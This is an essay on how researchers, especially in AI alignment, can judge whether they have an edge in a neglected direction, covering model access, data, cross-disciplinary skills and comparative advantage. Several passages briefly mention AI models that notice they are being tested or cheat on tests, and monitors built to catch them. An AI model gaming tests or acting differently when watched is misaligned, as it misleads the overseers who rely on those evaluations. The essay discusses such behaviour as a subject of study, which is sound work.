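Studying rare behaviour in real use also requires a company's cooperation. For the same system card, Anthropic screened 250,000 conversations from early testing for signs that the model was distressed, and found them in 0.48 per cent. An outsider with only a few hundred conversations might have found one or two cases.

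### When the edge is a stronger model

In two cases from 2026, the main advantage was a better model than anyone else had. One involved HAWK, a method of signing digital messages designed to withstand quantum computers. It was a candidate in a US government competition for new standards and had survived two years of expert review. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. For the smallest version, this cuts the expected work of breaking a key from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. The model, Claude Mythos Preview, found, developed and checked the attack in about 60 hours at a cost of roughly $100,000.

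The one researcher who worked with the model had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert in lattices, the branch of mathematics on which HAWK depends, and mostly gave advice such as how to keep track of ideas. According to Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026), HAWK's designers came from Leiden, a Dutch national research institute and other places. They had far more expertise than the researcher and strong reason to look for weaknesses.

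The direction was already public. Earlier work had proved that an attacker who could efficiently find a certain kind of symmetry in the lattice could use it to attack HAWK. That work left open whether such a symmetry could be found efficiently, and the model found one. Specialists could have pursued this, but it was presumably too laborious or unpromising for people working unaided.

In a companion project, Anthropic used the same model to improve an attack on a weakened form of AES, a widely used cipher. The first runs made no progress, and one ended with the message "there's nothing easy to find; this is the most-studied block cipher in existence". This is the economist's argument about the $20 bill, and it was wrong here. The model improved the attack only after a researcher had told it several times to keep looking for something new.

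The other case is OpenAI, which on 6 October 2026 posted 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 mathematical problems, all produced by an internal model. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI had tried about 4,000 problems. About 9 per cent of them therefore yielded a solution or progress. Dent (2026) reported in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent.

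The earlier AI search through 700 Erdős problems listed as open produced five solutions that seemed new, or less than 1 per cent. OpenAI chose different problems and counted partial progress, so the comparison is rough. Still, a person with the new model had good reason to try problems that would not have been worth attempting without it.

When one prompt is enough to answer a research question, the edge belongs to the company more than to any of its researchers, because hundreds of colleagues may be able to type the same prompt. An employee who claims an edge of her own has to say what she adds, such as a good choice of problem or the ability to tell whether the answer is right.

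### What outsiders can obtain

By late 2026, researchers outside the companies have a good deal of access. Anyone can pay to use the released models, and OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* came with an offer of free access to its best ChatGPT models for 100,000 scientists and mathematicians. The ten advances needed only about $2,000 of computing, at the price OpenAI charged for an existing model. HAWK cost fifty times as much, more than many university groups could have paid even if they had been allowed to use the model.

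These programmes give researchers a model's replies but not its weights. Outsiders who want to study internals can use open-weight models, which anyone can download, inspect and retrain. The best of these are some months behind the leading companies' models, so they can't be used to study behaviour that only the newest models show, though researchers can often train a behaviour into an open model and study it there, as Hua did.

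Fellowships are another way to get access. They commonly provide a mentor and computing power, but a fellow may still have to work with public models, so an applicant who needs internal ones should ask about them before accepting. Government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute and private organisations such as Apollo also test companies' models by agreement. The company decides in each case how much the testers may see.

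A subscription to the best released model gives a mathematician very little edge, since 100,000 others may have the same one for free. If she also has unpublished data that the model can work on, the data are her edge.

### How long access stays scarce

An edge from model access usually lasts weeks or months. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) reported that OpenAI obtained its ten results with an internal version of Astra, then its next major model, and released GPT-6 Astra to the public in early September 2026. Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June. The model that produced it was still unreleased on 29 July, according to a post on a cryptography blog, *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026). The programmer Simon Willison quotes an OpenAI researcher as saying that people at a leading company usually know what the best models can do "months" before everyone else.

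Suppose a researcher can use a model four months before its release. If her project takes three months, she finishes before anybody outside can start. If it takes a year, a rival who starts on the day of release and works at the same speed will finish four months after her, though a newer model may let the rival catch up sooner. In either case, if others would have taken up the problem as soon as they could, the world gets the result up to four months earlier because of her access.

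How much a four-month head start is worth depends on the result. A flaw in HAWK does far less damage if somebody finds it before governments and companies adopt the method. For most theorems, the head start will decide who gets the credit and change little else. Its value also changes if nobody else would have worked on the problem after the model's release, because then lack of access wasn't what kept them away.

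Data can stay scarce for much longer. Nobody can go back and record a past event, and companies may never publish the versions of a model they saved during training. But others may find a substitute. Some open-weight models come with versions saved during training, which may be enough to answer a question about training in general.

Exclusive access can also go out of date. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models, though with only modest effects on its behaviour so far. Anthropic's own staff can repeat the steering experiments on each new model, but an academic with permission to study only Sonnet 4.5 would still have exclusive access to a model that fewer people cared about.

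### What access costs its holder

A researcher who needs access to private data or a model depends on whoever grants it. Before publishing the attack on HAWK, Anthropic consulted US government and industry leaders, and it chose the date of the announcement. That is sensible for a weakness in cryptography, but an owner can delay other findings for worse reasons, especially if the findings make its product look unsafe. Before she starts, an outside researcher should get written terms covering what she may publish, who can delay publication and for how long, and what happens if the company withdraws the model halfway through.

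Even if the owner never interferes, the possibility that it could makes a researcher's published results less convincing. Readers who see three reassuring papers about a company's model can't tell whether there was a fourth that the company stopped. A prior agreement to publish regardless of the result helps, particularly if the researcher announces it before the work begins.

The form of a result determines whether others can check it. Outsiders can read and check a mathematical proof without the model that produced it, and OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* came with versions of some proofs that a computer can verify. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported that OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts within a day because a sign error had broken the argument in one and a construction on which the other two relied.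 The attack on HAWK is a program, so it can be tested by running it against a key.

The steering experiment is much harder to check because nobody outside Anthropic can repeat it without permission. Readers have to trust the company's scoring of the replies and its choice of steering strength. A researcher in this position can publish her prompts and all her null results, and run the same procedure on an open-weight model. She could also ask the company to let one sceptic repeat the central experiment.

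Mathematicians have objected to closed models even where they can check the proofs. An independent advisory group asked AI developers to stop testing advanced problems on proprietary models, TechSpot reported. OpenAI declined, saying that such tests help it develop better tools for mathematics. It released summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten results, so mathematicians have little information about how the model reached the others.

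Access can also produce more results than its holder can judge. The model took about a week to find the improved attack on AES, but two Anthropic researchers, neither of them a cryptographer, then needed nearly a month to convince themselves it was correct. Anthropic says checking has taken the vast majority of its researchers' time on this work. A specialist might have checked the attack much faster, so someone with a strong model but little knowledge of the field may do best to find a partner who knows it.

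Finally, access influences which questions people ask. Someone with a rare dataset tends to look for questions it can answer, and can come to think a question is worth answering because nobody else can answer it. The engineer's company may keep millions of records of its models at work, and she could count how often they cheat on tests in each programming language. Nobody else could produce those numbers, but they may not be useful to anyone. She can check by imagining that everyone had the records and asking whether she would still want to know the answer. She can also describe the question to people who might use the result, without mentioning the data, and see whether they would pay anything for it.

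## Skills and disciplinary background as an edge

A researcher can show a sceptic her dataset, but she can't as easily show that a skill will be useful in a field where nobody has tried it. Someone trained in statistical physics or neuroscience might see an opening in AI alignment and believe her training lets her do what researchers already in the field can't. She may be right, but she also hasn't done the years of reading they have, and she may see an opening only because she hasn't done that reading.

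Two large studies seem to conflict on whether working outside one's field helps. In prize contests, people whose field was further from a problem did somewhat better at solving it. Across millions of published papers, researchers did worse the further they moved from their earlier work. The second study uses far more data, but the contests seem closer to the situation of someone with a real edge.

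### Outsiders who solved firms' problems

InnoCentive is a website where companies post research problems and offer cash for solutions. In *Marginality and Problem Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search*, Jeppesen and Lakhani (2009) studied 166 problems posted there by 26 firms. The firms' own scientists had already failed to solve most of them, in some cases after several years of trying. Half the prizes were $25,000 or more. On average, about 240 people read the full description of a problem and ten submitted solutions. The firms declared 49 of the problems (30 per cent) solved.

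Some of the winners had unexpected backgrounds. One firm had noticed a pathology during a research programme and couldn't work out what it meant for the toxicity of its product, even after consulting specialists inside and outside the company. A protein crystallographer solved the problem with methods common in her field. Another firm wanted a food-grade polymer delivery system and gave prizes for four different solutions, which came from an aerospace physicist, a small agribusiness owner, an industrial scientist and a specialist in delivering drugs through the skin.

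To see whether such cases were typical, Jeppesen and Lakhani surveyed the 993 people who had submitted solutions and got 320 usable replies, 39 of them from winners. Each person rated how far the problem lay from their own expertise, from 1 (inside their field) through 4 (at its boundary) to 7 (outside it). After adjusting for time spent and for who had chosen to enter, Jeppesen and Lakhani report that each extra point raised the odds of winning by 3.3 per cent. Their standard error and type of model suggest that they mean 3.3 percentage points of probability, which would be a much bigger effect because only 12 per cent of the sample had won.

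Either way, the estimate is shaky. It is significant only at the 10 per cent level, so if distance made no difference, chance would produce an effect this large up to one time in ten. When Jeppesen and Lakhani left out people who had worked in teams, the evidence became slightly weaker. The simple correlation between distance and winning was 0.09, which is too small to distinguish from zero in a sample of 320. Winners were also twice as likely as other entrants to answer the survey, and they presumably knew that they had won when they rated how far the problem was from their own field. Having solved a problem that a company's chemists had not, they may have remembered it as further from their field than it was.

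The outsiders were still fairly close to their own fields. The average rating was 2.9, which is within a person's field but nearer to its boundary than its centre. Two-thirds of the respondents had doctorates. Nearly three-quarters of the winners had based their solution at least partly on an existing one, either their own or someone else's, and winners spent an average of 112 hours on the work, compared with 33 for the rest. People who listed fewer scientific interests did slightly better. The typical winner was therefore a specialist who recognised a neighbouring problem as one she mostly knew how to solve, then spent nearly three working weeks on it.

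Jeppesen and Lakhani expect success to fall again beyond some distance, but they couldn't observe this because people that far away probably never entered. They borrow the term *optimal marginality* for the best position, in which a person knows enough about a problem to work on it but isn't tied to the way its field usually thinks.

### The pivot penalty

A *pivot* is a move by a researcher away from the subjects and sources of their earlier work. In *The Pivot Penalty in Research* (2025), Hill, Yin and colleagues measured pivots by the journals that researchers cite. They counted how often a new paper cites each journal and compared this with the same author's papers from the previous three years:

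pivot size = 1 − (a · b) / (|a| |b|),

where a is the list of counts for the new paper and b the list for the earlier ones. If both cite the same journals in the same proportions, the pivot size is 0. If they have no journal in common, it is 1. An author who used to cite journals A and B equally, and now cites A and C equally, has made a pivot of 0.5. That is about average for a paper in a field where its author has published before. When researchers publish in a broad field that is new to them, the average is about 0.7.

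A paper counted as a hit if its citations put it in the top 5 per cent for its field and year. Among 25.8 million papers, 7.4 per cent of those with the smallest pivots became hits, compared with 2.2 per cent of those with the largest. Hill and colleagues estimate that switching to a new broad field is associated with a 40 per cent lower chance of a hit. These figures exclude unpublished papers. A third of the preprints with the largest pivots had not appeared in a journal after five years, whereas almost all of those with the smallest pivots had. If the same holds for papers in general, only about 1.5 per cent of the largest pivots that people write up become hits.

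The pattern appears in patents and in 93.5 per cent of the 153 scientific fields that Hill and colleagues could test. The exceptions are small fields. The three largest are in computer science, where the measure works less well because databases treat each year's conference proceedings as a new journal, which can make researchers seem to have moved when they have not changed subject. Larger computer science fields show the usual penalty. But alignment researchers publish mostly at conferences and online, so the exact size of the penalty may not apply to them.

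Hill and colleagues compared papers by the same person and found that each researcher's larger pivots did worse than their smaller ones, so a tendency for weaker researchers to pivot more does not fully explain why larger pivots do worse. But people may also change direction when they have run out of good ideas, in which case their next paper would have done badly anyway.

Retractions help with this problem because they push people to move at a time they didn't choose. Hill and colleagues took 13,455 retracted papers and compared researchers who had cited them before the retraction, excluding the papers' own authors, with similar researchers who had cited other papers from the same journal and year. After a retraction, the researchers who had relied on the paper made larger pivots and wrote fewer hit papers than the comparison group. This is good evidence that moving itself makes hits less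 likely. But someone who moves because of a retraction isn't choosing her new subject for what she can bring to it, so the comparison probably overstates how much moving would hurt someone with an edge.

Covid-19 drew in researchers from distant fields, who wrote many of the roughly 95,000 papers published about it in 2020. Those papers were too recent to have many citations, so Hill and colleagues judged them by how often earlier papers in the same journal had become hits. Teams writing about Covid were 28 per cent larger than was usual in their fields, and they included unusually many people who had not worked together before. Larger teams and teams with new members did better overall, but within each type of team larger pivots still did worse than smaller ones. But this penalty appeared in only 60 per cent of fields for Covid papers, compared with 90 per cent for other papers that year.

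A newcomer therefore can't count on a new co-author to remove the penalty. But the comparison is only between teams with and without new members, so it doesn't show how much the right co-author would help. A team that recruits an expert in the new subject may do better than one that recruits another newcomer.

The Unjournal, which commissions public reviews of research, had one evaluator assess an earlier version of the work. According to *Evaluation Summary and Metrics* (Kao and Reinstein, 2025), the evaluator praised the data and the breadth of the result but cautioned that the rewards for pivoting may come late, that journals' preferences may have changed over time, and that pivots may need to be measured by field instead of by journal.

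The published version addresses most of this. The penalty is about the same whether Hill and colleagues count citations over two, five or ten years. It remains when they measure pivots by field, and it also appears in the stock market's valuation of patents, which journal editors don't influence. The evaluator also complained that Hill and colleagues had not explored the benefits of pivoting enough, and this is harder to answer. If a newcomer's clumsy paper gives specialists the idea for three excellent ones, the measure counts her pivot as a failure and credits the three successes to people who did not pivot.

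The penalty for changing fields may be smaller for people who have little to leave behind. Xiang, David and colleagues (2026), in *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots*, studied 171,347 applications for doctoral places at a large American university. After adjusting for grades and other differences, they found that an average pivot from an applicant's previous subject lowered the chance of admission from 15 per cent to about 14.2. Those who pivoted and enrolled also took longer to finish, with about an 11 per cent lower chance of graduating at any given time. But they published as much as the others and got as many citations, so the disadvantage at this stage seems to be mainly in getting in and catching up. They were also no more likely to produce exceptional work, which counts against the idea that pivoting is risky but offers a large potential reward.

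### How both results can be true

Contestants chose their problems after reading descriptions of them. Nearly 15,000 people opened at least one description, but fewer than 7 per cent of them submitted a solution. Those who did mostly thought they had something to offer. Researchers who pivot may instead be responding to funding, a supervisor or a pandemic.

This kind of selection could produce the whole advantage of distance even if distance itself doesn't help. An outsider who reads a chemistry problem knows that chemists will enter, so she may enter only if her idea is unusually good, while a chemist may enter with an ordinary one. Jeppesen and Lakhani discuss the same possibility for women, whom they treat as social outsiders. In their sample, 7 of the 32 women had won, compared with 32 of the 288 men. Women on the margins of their professions may see problems differently, or women may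 have entered only when they were confident of winning. The data can't separate these two explanations.

Even if outsiders do well only when they have a specific idea that fits, an outsider with such an idea is still in a good position, though being an outsider doesn't give her one.

Before anyone entered, InnoCentive's staff and the firm's scientists also wrote two or three pages that stated the problem in terms people from other fields could follow and gave criteria for a solution. A researcher pursuing an unworked direction has to do this herself, which means finding out whether the problem is open, which version of it matters and what evidence would satisfy people. Knowing the field helps most with this part, and an outsider who is excellent at solving problems may be poor at it.

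The judges also didn't know who had submitted each solution. Referees usually care how a paper connects with the literature they know, and readers are more likely to notice a paper by someone they have heard of. Some of the pivot penalty may therefore come from being unknown in the new field, which would harm a researcher's career without meaning that her work was worse. Given the results for patents, this is unlikely to explain the whole penalty.

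A contest can work well for the firm even when each entrant is unlikely to win. If ten people enter and each independently has a 5 per cent chance of solving the problem, the firm has a 40 per cent chance of getting a solution. In the actual contests, 59 of the 993 people who submitted anything won a prize, or about 6 per cent. A field may gain a lot when outsiders work on its problems, even if most of them would have done better in their own fields.

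A direction can be new to a field without being new to the researcher. Suppose a statistician has spent ten years detecting rare events in noisy data and now applies the same methods to records of AI models at work. This may be new to alignment, but she will still cite much of the same work as before, so her pivot will be modest. If she instead drops statistics and starts training language models, she makes a very large pivot into a crowded area. The pivot penalty is a strong argument against switching to language model training, but a weaker one against applying her existing methods to AI records.

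Hill and colleagues' results on novelty fit this distinction. For every pair of journals that a paper cites, they measured whether researchers cite the two together more or less often than chance would predict. They call a paper novel if at least a tenth of its pairs are rarer than chance, and conventional if its median pair is more common than that of most papers. Earlier research had found that hit papers tend to be both, combining mostly familiar sources with a few unusual ones. Papers with large pivots are usually novel but tend not to be conventional. The field would get more from seeing how a newcomer's approach connects with what people there already know, though her instinct may be to stress how different it is.

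That is only a partial remedy, because a substantial penalty remains after adjusting for both qualities. A partner in the new field may also help. In Xiang and colleagues' data, applicants with a reference from someone who had published in their new subject faced a penalty about three-quarters smaller, although the difference was not statistically significant on the main measure. Such a reference shows that someone in the field has looked at the applicant's work and thinks it belongs there, which is useful outside doctoral admissions too.

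### The sampling methods that statisticians missed

Bayesian statisticians took up Markov chain Monte Carlo, a set of sampling methods from physics, around 1990. Its history shows that a researcher's disciplinary background can be a real advantage, though one that can take a long time to produce results.

By the early 1980s some engineers and computer scientists were also using the methods, including Geoffrey Hinton, who applied them to an early kind of neural network. Statisticians could thus have learned of them from at least two neighbouring fields, as well as from their own journal. Radford Neal, who took his doctorate with Hinton and later became known for this work, thinks that nobody made the connection. He believes the methods were so obviously worth trying on Bayesian problems that no statistician would have considered doing so and then decided against it.

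Neal made the next connection himself. In 1987 physicists had invented a faster version, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which explores a probability distribution by simulating a ball rolling over a landscape. Neal began using it for Bayesian neural networks in 1992 and often found it hundreds or thousands of times faster than simpler methods. He gave talks about it and made it a major theme of his thesis, which became a book. His 1993 review explained nearly all the physicists' methods in terms statisticians could easily follow.

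Few statisticians used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo until Neal wrote another review in 2010. The method is now part of standard software such as Stan. Slow computers may explain some of the delay before 1990, but they don't explain why, for most of the next twenty years, statisticians ignored a method that saved so much computing. Neal blames such delays partly on researchers' incentives, including the trouble of learning new tools. Status may be another reason, since mathematicians tend to look down on messy numerical work.

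Neal had an unusually clear ability edge. He could explain what the method did, show that it worked on a problem statisticians cared about, and measure the gain. Even so, a researcher in his position who judged the idea by its reception after five years would have concluded that it had failed. Someone who brings a method from another field should therefore plan both to get it working and to get people to use it, and may be good at only one of these.

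We also know about this case because it ended well. People rarely write about methods that a physicist brought to statistics and that proved useless there.

### Two theories brought into alignment

Alignment research has had several arrivals of this kind, and two of them have produced results that outsiders can assess.

Singular learning theory is a branch of statistics that the mathematician Sumio Watanabe built with tools from algebraic geometry. It deals with models in which many different settings of the parameters produce the same behaviour, as happens in neural networks, and for which the usual statistical formulas fail. For a learner that follows Bayes' rule, the theory scores each region of possible settings by roughly

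nL + λ log n,

where n is the number of training examples, L is the average error in that region, and λ, the *learning coefficient*, measures how complex the solution there is. The region with the lowest score wins. While n is small, a crude solution with a low λ can win. As n grows the error counts for more, and at some point the learner switches to a solution that is more complex and more accurate.

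Timaeus, a research group founded in 2023, hopes to use this to detect when a model acquires a new ability during training. In 2024 its researchers and their colleagues estimated λ throughout the training of a small language model with about 3 million parameters. The estimates divided training into stages that matched changes in behaviour. The model first learned which words commonly follow each other, then common phrases, and then how to continue a pattern that appeared earlier in the text.

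Joar Skalse, an alignment researcher, argued in 2023 that the theory explains which solutions are simple for a given network, but not why those solutions should fit the world, which is what people want to know when they ask why neural networks work on new data. The theory also describes a Bayesian learner, whereas companies train models by gradient descent, which adjusts the parameters in small steps. For a large network, researchers can only estimate λ, using a method adapted from the physicists' sampling methods, and it is hard to know how good the estimates are.

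Simplex, founded by the neuroscientist Adam Shai and the physicist Paul Riechers, works from computational mechanics, a theory from physics about what a system must remember to predict its surroundings. Suppose a hidden process with three states produces a stream of symbols. An ideal predictor that sees only the symbols tracks the probability of each state and updates it after every symbol. We can plot those three probabilities as a point in a triangle. For some processes, the points the predictor reaches form a fractal, a shape with detail at every scale.

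In 2024 Shai, Riechers and colleagues trained a small transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, to predict the next symbol from such a process. They then looked for the fractal in the network's internal activity and found it using only a linear map from the activity to the triangle. They knew from the theory exactly what shape to look for. Somebody without that background would probably not have thought to check for the fractal, so it gave them an edge.

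The obvious objection is that they had built the process and knew its hidden states. Nobody knows the hidden states behind ordinary English, and there would be an enormous number of them. A network may also make little use of a structure found in its activity.

In both cases the newcomers could do something that people already in alignment could not, and they produced results that others can check. The doubts are about whether success on small models will lead to anything useful for large ones. Knowledge of algebraic geometry or physics doesn't answer that question, and people who have spent years working with large models may be better placed to judge it.

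Some funders are looking for more such people. In July 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project, a fund of about £15 million that offered grants of up to £1 million. It published lists of open questions for specialists in subjects such as complexity theory, economics and cognitive science. Like the problems InnoCentive posted for firms, these questions are described in terms that outsiders can recognise. They don't come with equally clear criteria for success, because alignment researchers don't agree on any. If an idea fits one of the questions, a lack of willing funders no longer explains why it has been neglected.

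### What AI does to skill edges

Researchers who keep to the same topics can still find their skills losing value when their field changes. Bao, Lu and Li (2025), in *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science*, followed more than 5,000 machine-learning researchers around 2012, when a neural network called AlexNet won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin and deep learning began to displace older statistical methods. Afterwards, researchers who stayed close to their old topics published more papers than those who moved, but the papers had less impact. Previously successful researchers were slower to change. Impact per author kept rising the further researchers moved, the opposite of the usual pivot penalty.

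The result covers one field during one upheaval, and Bao and colleagues don't apply it to scientific careers in general. But it suggests that how much researchers lose by pivoting depends on how valuable their old expertise still is, and that staying put is also risky when that value is falling quickly.

AI is now lowering the value of some research skills. In *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), AI models and 24 human experts worked on eight open-ended problems in AI research. Each model designed experiments and drew conclusions from them, while a separate coding agent did the programming. A model scored 2 if it matched the best expert's result with half the computing. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, at about a thirtieth of the cost of an expert's run. The margin of error is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, but the model is ahead of the best expert even at the low end. Since December 2025, the leading models'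 scores have doubled about every three months.

In these tasks, the model had a fixed problem and a score to improve. A researcher whose edge is running tidy experiments on well-defined problems, or coding them quickly, should assume that others can now buy much the same work. This applies to many people whose ability would have given them an edge in 2023.

Models do less well at judging which work is worth doing. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing and an estimated 77 per cent for another human expert. The comparison favours the humans somewhat, because the researchers had discussed their disagreements before settling on their answers. The test also measures agreement with experts, who can be wrong, particularly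 about neglected directions, so a model would score lower for recognising the merit of an idea that everyone in the field underrates.

The gap between 60 and 77 per cent is not large, and models are improving too fast for it to be a sound basis for a career. For a year-long project, though, skill at choosing good problems still looks like a better edge than skill at carrying out the research.

Edges that come from combining two fields are harder to assess. Leading models are trained on the textbooks of both statistical physics and Bayesian statistics, so a statistician in Neal's day with access to one could have learned within a minute how to draw samples from an awkward distribution. If a researcher's edge is that she has read two literatures, she now shares it with anyone who thinks to ask a model. She can check whether this applies to her by describing the problem to a good public model,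 without mentioning her own field, and seeing whether the answer includes her method.

If it does, she may still be the best person to do the work, but she can't explain the neglect by saying nobody else could have had the idea. If it doesn't, her edge may lie in something people in her old field know from practice and seldom write down, such as which textbook methods fail on real data and what the failure looks like. The crystallographer who solved the toxicology problem used methods that were routine to her colleagues, but she needed enough experience with them to recognise, from a few pages about someone else's problem, that they would work.

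## Comparing the unworked direction with the best alternative

A researcher can have an advantage in an unworked direction and still be wrong to pursue it. Suppose the statistician who has spent ten years detecting rare events could search the records of AI models at work better than anyone else. She might still do more good in a team of fifty that tests models for dangerous behaviour, if the team has no statistician and its results matter more.

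Being better at something than anyone else in the world is an absolute advantage, but people sometimes mistake it for a comparative advantage and conclude that they should do that thing. A narrow absolute advantage is easy to come by. Whoever wrote a company's billing software is probably the world's leading expert on it, but the company may have little more for her to do, while another organisation badly needs a programmer of ordinary ability.

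The statistician could also rule herself out of the popular work too soon because she thinks plenty of other people could do it. She hasn't seen the other candidates, but the person hiring has, so she can spend a few days applying and find out whether she is as replaceable as she thinks.

### Carlie and Dave

80,000 Hours' *Should you play to your comparative advantage when choosing your career?*, a set of notes from a charity that gives career advice, shows how the best choice for one person can depend on what another person does. Carlie and Dave can each work in research or in outreach, and they would do this much good:

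| Person | Research | Outreach |
|---|---|---|
| Carlie | 2 | 7 |
| Dave | 1 | 4 |

If a second worker in a field adds as much as the first, both should do outreach, for a total of 11, and neither needs to know what the other is doing.

Now suppose that returns diminish so sharply that a second person in either field adds nothing. If Carlie does research and Dave does outreach, they produce 2 + 4 = 6 units. If they swap, they produce 7 + 1 = 8. Dave should therefore do research, although Carlie is twice as productive at it and he would produce more in outreach. Moving from outreach to research lowers Dave's output by 3 units, whereas the same move would lower Carlie's by 5.

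When the popular work already has enough people, an unworked direction can be a good choice even for someone with no special advantage in it. If Dave were exactly as good as Carlie at both jobs, one of them should still do research, because a second person in outreach would add nothing.

Economists usually define comparative advantage by ratios, which give the opposite result here. Carlie gives up 3.5 units of outreach for each unit of research she does, and Dave gives up 4, so Carlie has the comparative advantage in research. Whether to compare differences or ratios depends on how the two kinds of work combine. If their values add, as they do for unrelated projects, differences are the right comparison and Dave should do research. But if each kind of work is useless without the other, so that their values multiply, Carlie should do research, as the ratios imply. Assigning Carlie to outreach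 and Dave to research then produces 7 × 1 = 7, while the reverse produces 4 × 2 = 8.

In an appendix, 80,000 Hours gets the opposite result for multiplied values, but only because its table gives Dave 3 units of outreach instead of 4. Few researchers could estimate their own output, let alone a colleague's, precisely enough to rule out an error of that size.

### If Dave won't move

The arrangement worth 8 needs Dave's cooperation. If he will do outreach whatever Carlie does, she adds 2 by doing research and nothing by joining him, so she should do research. Together they then produce only 6, but she can't raise that to 8 on her own.

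This assumes that Dave keeps the one useful place. If Carlie could take it from him, for instance by winning the only job, outreach would rise from 4 to 7. That gain of 3 is more than the 2 she would add in research, even if Dave then does nothing useful.

A strong researcher may see that a less experienced colleague could handle an unworked direction well, leaving her free for popular work, where she is needed more. But if the colleague doesn't intend to leave the popular work, the stronger researcher has to compare what she would add to each direction, assuming everyone else stays where they are. She may add more to the unworked direction, even though in a better-organised field someone else would be working on it.

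### A field without prices

80,000 Hours says people should consider comparative advantage, and not just where they would do the most good if nobody else adjusted, when three conditions hold. Returns must diminish or different kinds of work must depend on each other, people must respond to one another's choices, and their skills must fit badly with the work the group needs.

The first condition holds in alignment research. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* gives an example from late 2025, when interpretability researchers could have a large impact much more easily by studying reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, than by joining the many people already studying sparse autoencoders. Different kinds of alignment work also depend on each other. For example, a cheating detector is of little use until somebody has collected examples of cheating to test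 it on.

The third condition probably holds too, since alignment researchers come mostly from mathematics and computer science. 80,000 Hours describes a doctor, Greg Lewis, who studied how much good doctors do and concluded that he could do more in another career. Few researchers in effective altruism, a movement to do as much good as possible with limited resources, had medical training, so Lewis thought he probably had a comparative advantage in research on biological risks. He might have been an equally good researcher in some other subject, but others could have replaced him there more easily.

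The second condition is doubtful. In a market, prices coordinate people's choices. If Portugal is relatively better than Britain at making wine, Portuguese producers earn more from wine and can choose well without studying British cloth-making. Nobody pays alignment researchers in proportion to the good they do, so they have to learn about gaps in other ways. Directories and funders' lists of open questions help. But companies keep some of their work secret, and a researcher who learns of a gap may have a contract, visa or supervisor that keeps her from filling it. Researchers also disagree sharply about which work is useful, and someone who thinks an area is pointless won't move into it to replace someone who has left.

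Because people coordinate only partially, 80,000 Hours suggests that a person start with the option where they would do the most good if nobody else changed plans, and adjust that choice only as far as they have evidence about what others can and will do. This evidence is best when two people who know each other are choosing between the same two jobs. In the charity's early days, Benjamin Todd and Matt could each have run it or taken a well-paid job to fund it. They judged that Todd would run it better and Matt would earn more, so Todd became chief executive. Two colleagues could decide in the same way which of them should take an unworked direction.

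When the group is larger, a researcher can easily compare herself with the wrong people. If everyone in her office can train a language model, she may undervalue her own ability to do it, though the skill is rare among people who understand the biology her direction needs. A neuroscientist whose friends are all lawyers may make the opposite mistake and think that no alignment researcher knows what she knows.

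### How large the edge has to be

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a crowded direction yields 5 units of output for each researcher who joins it and an unworked one yields 2 for a typical entrant. A researcher who is three times as productive as a typical entrant in the unworked direction would produce 6 there, so she should choose it. If she is actually only twice as productive, she would produce 4 and should join the crowded direction, even though her advantage is large by most standards. She would need to be two and a half times as productive as a typical entrant to break even.

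The opposite mistake is easier to overlook. A researcher who is unusually productive in the unworked direction may be good at research in general, in which case she would also add more than 5 to the crowded one. The table compares a researcher who would be typical in the crowded direction with one who would be 50% more productive there.

| Productivity in the unworked direction, relative to a typical entrant | What she adds there | Better choice if she would add 5 to the crowded direction | Better choice if she would add 7.5 |
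|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 4 | Crowded | Crowded |
| 3 times | 6 | Unworked | Crowded |
| 4 times | 8 | Unworked | Unworked |

General talent therefore doesn't favour the unworked direction. Only the part of her advantage that she would lose by working on something else does.

The same calculation can include an information edge. In the earlier example, the engineer's private signal raised the chance that her direction was good from 19 to 49 per cent, an increase of about two and a half times. If the 2 units a typical entrant can expect already reflect a 19 per cent success rate, her signal raises her own expected return to just over 5 units. She would then be almost exactly at the break-even point, despite having strong evidence and a good explanation of why the direction had been neglected.

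The figure of 5 can overstate what she has to match if the crowded direction has a fixed number of posts. Suppose she would produce 5 in such a post, while the runner-up would produce 4 in it and 3 in another job. If she takes the post, together they produce 5 + 3 = 8. If she turns it down, the runner-up produces 4, so she needs only 4 from the unworked direction to match that total. To do that, she now has to be only twice as productive as a typical entrant.

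She can't assess the runner-up, but the hiring manager can. 80,000 Hours recommends asking hiring managers how much the candidate would contribute, how much the next-best person would, what the other candidates would do if they didn't get the job, and how large a yearly donation the manager's organisation would accept in place of the candidate. The answers will be rough, and managers have reasons to flatter somebody they want to hire, but they have seen more candidates than she has.

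Nobody else works in this direction, so nobody can give her a reliable figure for her productivity in it, and she has to rely almost entirely on her own judgement. Here, what she should do with the next year depends on whether that figure is two or three.

### How Google DeepMind's interpretability team chose

A team at Google DeepMind had aimed to reverse-engineer neural networks, which means working out in nearly complete detail how they produce their answers. In December 2025, it announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had given up that aim and would instead work on safety problems chosen partly by comparative advantage.

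*Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025), written by the team's leader, describes how the team chooses its work. The team starts with everything it could do to help artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most kinds of work) go well. It keeps the work it thinks is essential to that goal, then narrows this to what suits interpretability researchers particularly well, and finally to what it can test on today's models. Because the team considers importance before comparative advantage, it rules out unimportant problems even if interpretability researchers could solve them very well.

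The team listed five advantages that it expects many interpretability researchers to share:

- They can work with a model's internals, for instance by steering it or by building cheap monitors that read its activity.
- They have practice at investigating one piece of behaviour in depth until they can explain it reliably.
- They are used to testing several competing explanations when nobody knows the right answer.
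- They can take a single odd response and pick out the main factors behind it.
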